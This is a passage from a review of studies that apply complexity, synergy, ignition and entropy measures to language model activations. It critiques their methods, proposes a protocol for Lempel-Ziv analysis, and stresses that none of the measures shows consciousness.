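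The metastability values are also no evidence of coordination between channels. For 128 channels with unrelated phases, the standard deviation of R(t) would be √(1 − π/4)/√128, or 0.041. The measured values are between 0.039 and 0.041.

Ugail and Howard scored each trial by the distance of its H from 0.7, then averaged the scores. Average H was closer to 0.7 under noisy sampling than under reasoning, but the average score was lower (0.942 compared with 0.986). This can happen because greater variation between trials lowers the average score, even if the mean H is close to 0.7.

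Ugail and Howard stress that their index does not measure consciousness or subjective experience. They describe the target of 0.7 as a heuristic and recommend repeating the metastability analysis in other frequency bands. They note that their conditions differ in vocabulary, periodicity and output entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token), and call for controls that match output entropy. They suggest that their index gives a richer description than LZ, but they did not compute LZ on the same recordings.

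### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues controlled better for the text. Their signal was the length of each attention head's output vector over 100 generated tokens. In one model, they replaced attention heads with experts, subnetworks that the model switches on selectively. The prompts covered six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to imagining the future.

Researchers estimated synergy and redundancy over time for each pair of units. Synergy is information available only from both units together, and redundancy is information that each unit provides on its own. They ranked the units on each quantity and subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, units in the middle layers were the most synergistic in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, which has published training snapshots, this pattern was absent at first and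 emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The team then switched off units and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They gave the damaged model the text that the intact one had written, so differences in text could not explain the result. The predictions changed more when they switched off the most synergistic units first than when they switched units off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

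These experiments show that the measure identifies important parts of the model. They don't fully separate the effect of synergy from that of depth, because the synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, while the random ones come from all layers. Comparing the synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers would separate the two effects. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that the length of an output vector leaves out much of what a head encodes, and that their analysis covers attention heads but not feed-forward blocks.

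### Abrupt changes across layers

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) treats a language model's successive layers as steps in time. Global workspace theory predicts that information becomes available throughout the brain suddenly, once a stimulus passes a threshold. To look for a counterpart in language models, Rahbar trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict a linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the residual stream. The index is the steepness β of an S-shaped curve fitted to the classifiers' accuracy across layers.

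The average was 130 for nine ordinary transformers and 69 for two Mamba models, which have no attention heads. As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels the classifiers had to learn, and the average over the 11 models tested fell from 113 to 12. The drop shows that the classifiers found real linguistic information, but not that the steepness of the curve can be measured accurately.

According to Rahbar's formula, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/β layers. For β = 130 this is 0.03 of a layer, but accuracy was measured only once per layer. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring layers, a wide range of steep curves fits almost equally well. In 23% of cases, the fitted β reached 300, the maximum Rahbar allowed. Leaving those cases out reduced the averages to 77 and 36, which still put the rise within about a tenth of a layer or less. The difference between architectures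 may be real, but the index is a poor measure of its size.

The choice of axis also affected the score. Huginn, a model that passes its activations through the same block many times, scored 111 along its depth, below the average for ordinary transformers, and 235 along its repetitions, well above that average. Rahbar had predicted that Huginn would score highest, so the axis determined whether the result supported the prediction. Rahbar, too, states that the index does not measure consciousness.

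*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) followed single coordinates through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the correlation between neighbouring layers increased with depth. This increase alone is weak evidence of organised dynamics, because the correlation between neighbouring steps in a running total of independent random numbers also increases, from 0.71 between the first two steps to 0.98 between the 31st and 32nd.

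In *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, Li (2025) looked directly for signs of consciousness. Li applied measures from integrated information theory to sequences of representations from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, and found no statistically significant indicators of consciousness. Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because the theory can't be applied to a recording alone.

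### How the layer and the estimator shape the result

Entropy can rise, fall or dip across the layers of a language model, depending on which vectors the analyst compares. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the vectors of all tokens within one prompt. They calculated how evenly the vectors spread over different directions:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the total squared length that lies along direction i. S is 0 if all vectors point the same way, and ln N if N vectors have equal length and lie at right angles. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) used the same type of entropy but compared the last tokens of different prompts. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to convert each vector into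 binary digits, then added up the entropies of the individual digits.

| Study | Vectors compared | Models | Entropy from first to last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one prompt | Pythia-410M | Dips in the middle |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last tokens of 10,000 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B | Rises, then falls |
| Cho and colleagues | Tokens at one position in 262,144 texts | Llama 3.2-1B | Rises |

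These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first describes variety within a text and the others describe variety between texts. But a paper that reported only "entropy in the middle layers", without saying which kind of variety it measured, could support opposite conclusions.

The entropy S used by Skean and colleagues doesn't depend on the choice of axes, which is an advantage over LZ. But it also doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so it can't replace LZ as a measure of patterns over time. S is also sensitive to outliers. For 100 vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, S is 4.6, but if one of them becomes 100 times as long, S falls to 0.10. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token of a text often has such extreme activations, so repeating the analysis without it would show how much of the dip comes from that token.

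Measurements also depend on where within a layer they are taken. Skean and colleagues found the dip mainly after the model added each component's output to the residual stream, while the outputs themselves often showed only mild compression. Repeated tokens lowered entropy mostly in the middle layers and random tokens raised it mostly in the first few, so a comparison between repetitive and noisy text can change with the layers chosen.

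The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the set varies locally. Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. These estimates tend to rise in the early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as almost all standard layers do. They also showed that the true dimension is zero in every layer of a language model, because finite sequences of tokens can produce only a countable set of separate points.

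Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates reflect how variance spreads over directions, which would explain why they rose and fell with entropy. Other estimators give different results. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) found that a neighbour-based estimate stayed flat as models became wider, while a linear estimate grew in proportion to width. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), first-layer activations resembled random vectors and last-layer activations had a low dimension, but the exact dimension depended on the distance measure.

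### A minimal protocol for LZ

LZ would be open to all of these problems, as well as those known from brain recordings. A credible study of LZ in a language model would need at least the following steps:

1. Fix the units, time axis, threshold, counting rule and divisor before computing any values. Generated tokens are the most defensible time axis, and single-channel LZ is preferable to joint LZ, which depends on the order of the units.
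2. Record long texts, and repeat the analysis at several lengths. With 256 tokens, N/log₂N is 32, so one additional pattern raises normalised LZ by 0.03. The whole drop from N2 to N3 sleep in the study by Aamodt and colleagues was 0.045. With 2,048 tokens, one pattern changes the value by only 0.005.
3. Measure layers throughout the network, including any that the researchers alter. For the residual stream, use the original axes and many random rotations, since rotation can change LZ without changing what the model does.
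4. Match the text. When comparing two networks, give both the same saved text. When comparing two kinds of text, match them for output entropy and for the share of repeated tokens. An untrained network processing the same texts would show how much of the difference requires learning.
5. Compare LZ with simpler measures of the same signals, such as the autocorrelation that Montoya and colleagues recommend for EEG. Since one lag can miss rhythms, the comparison should include the full power spectrum and the method of Mediano and colleagues for separating spectrum from phase.
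6. Treat prompts as the independent observations, not tokens or repeated trials with one prompt, and test the result on new prompts.
7. Report every pipeline on a list registered in advance, as in a multiverse analysis.

Like recording awake, paralysed volunteers, the fourth step changes or removes the suspected confound separately from the state of interest. Two studies show parts of how to do this. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) found that the unpredictability of a model's hidden states reflected the complexity of a formal language beyond what the model's errors in predicting tokens revealed. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) compared the entropy of a model's representations with that of the number sequences it received. The input measure depended only on how often values occurred, so a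 repeating cycle and a random sequence could have had the same entropy. For LZ, the texts must also match in how predictable each token is from the earlier ones.

Researchers could also adapt PCI, which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) changed the vector of one token at the input and followed the effect through later layers and tokens, but did not compute LZ on the response. Computing it would measure how a disturbance spreads through the model, though the result would still depend on the text and the axes.

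If a difference in LZ passed this protocol, it would be reproducible, and neither the variety of the text nor an arbitrary choice of axes would explain it. Researchers could then use it to study how training changes a network or how a network processes difficult problems. If the difference also remained after the comparison with the spectrum, LZ would provide information that simpler measures do not.

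Passing these tests would not show that a higher value means more consciousness. In people, evidence from behaviour and reports supports that interpretation, but none of the seven steps provides such evidence for language models. A model could pass every test because it stores more context from one token to the next, whether or not it experiences anything.
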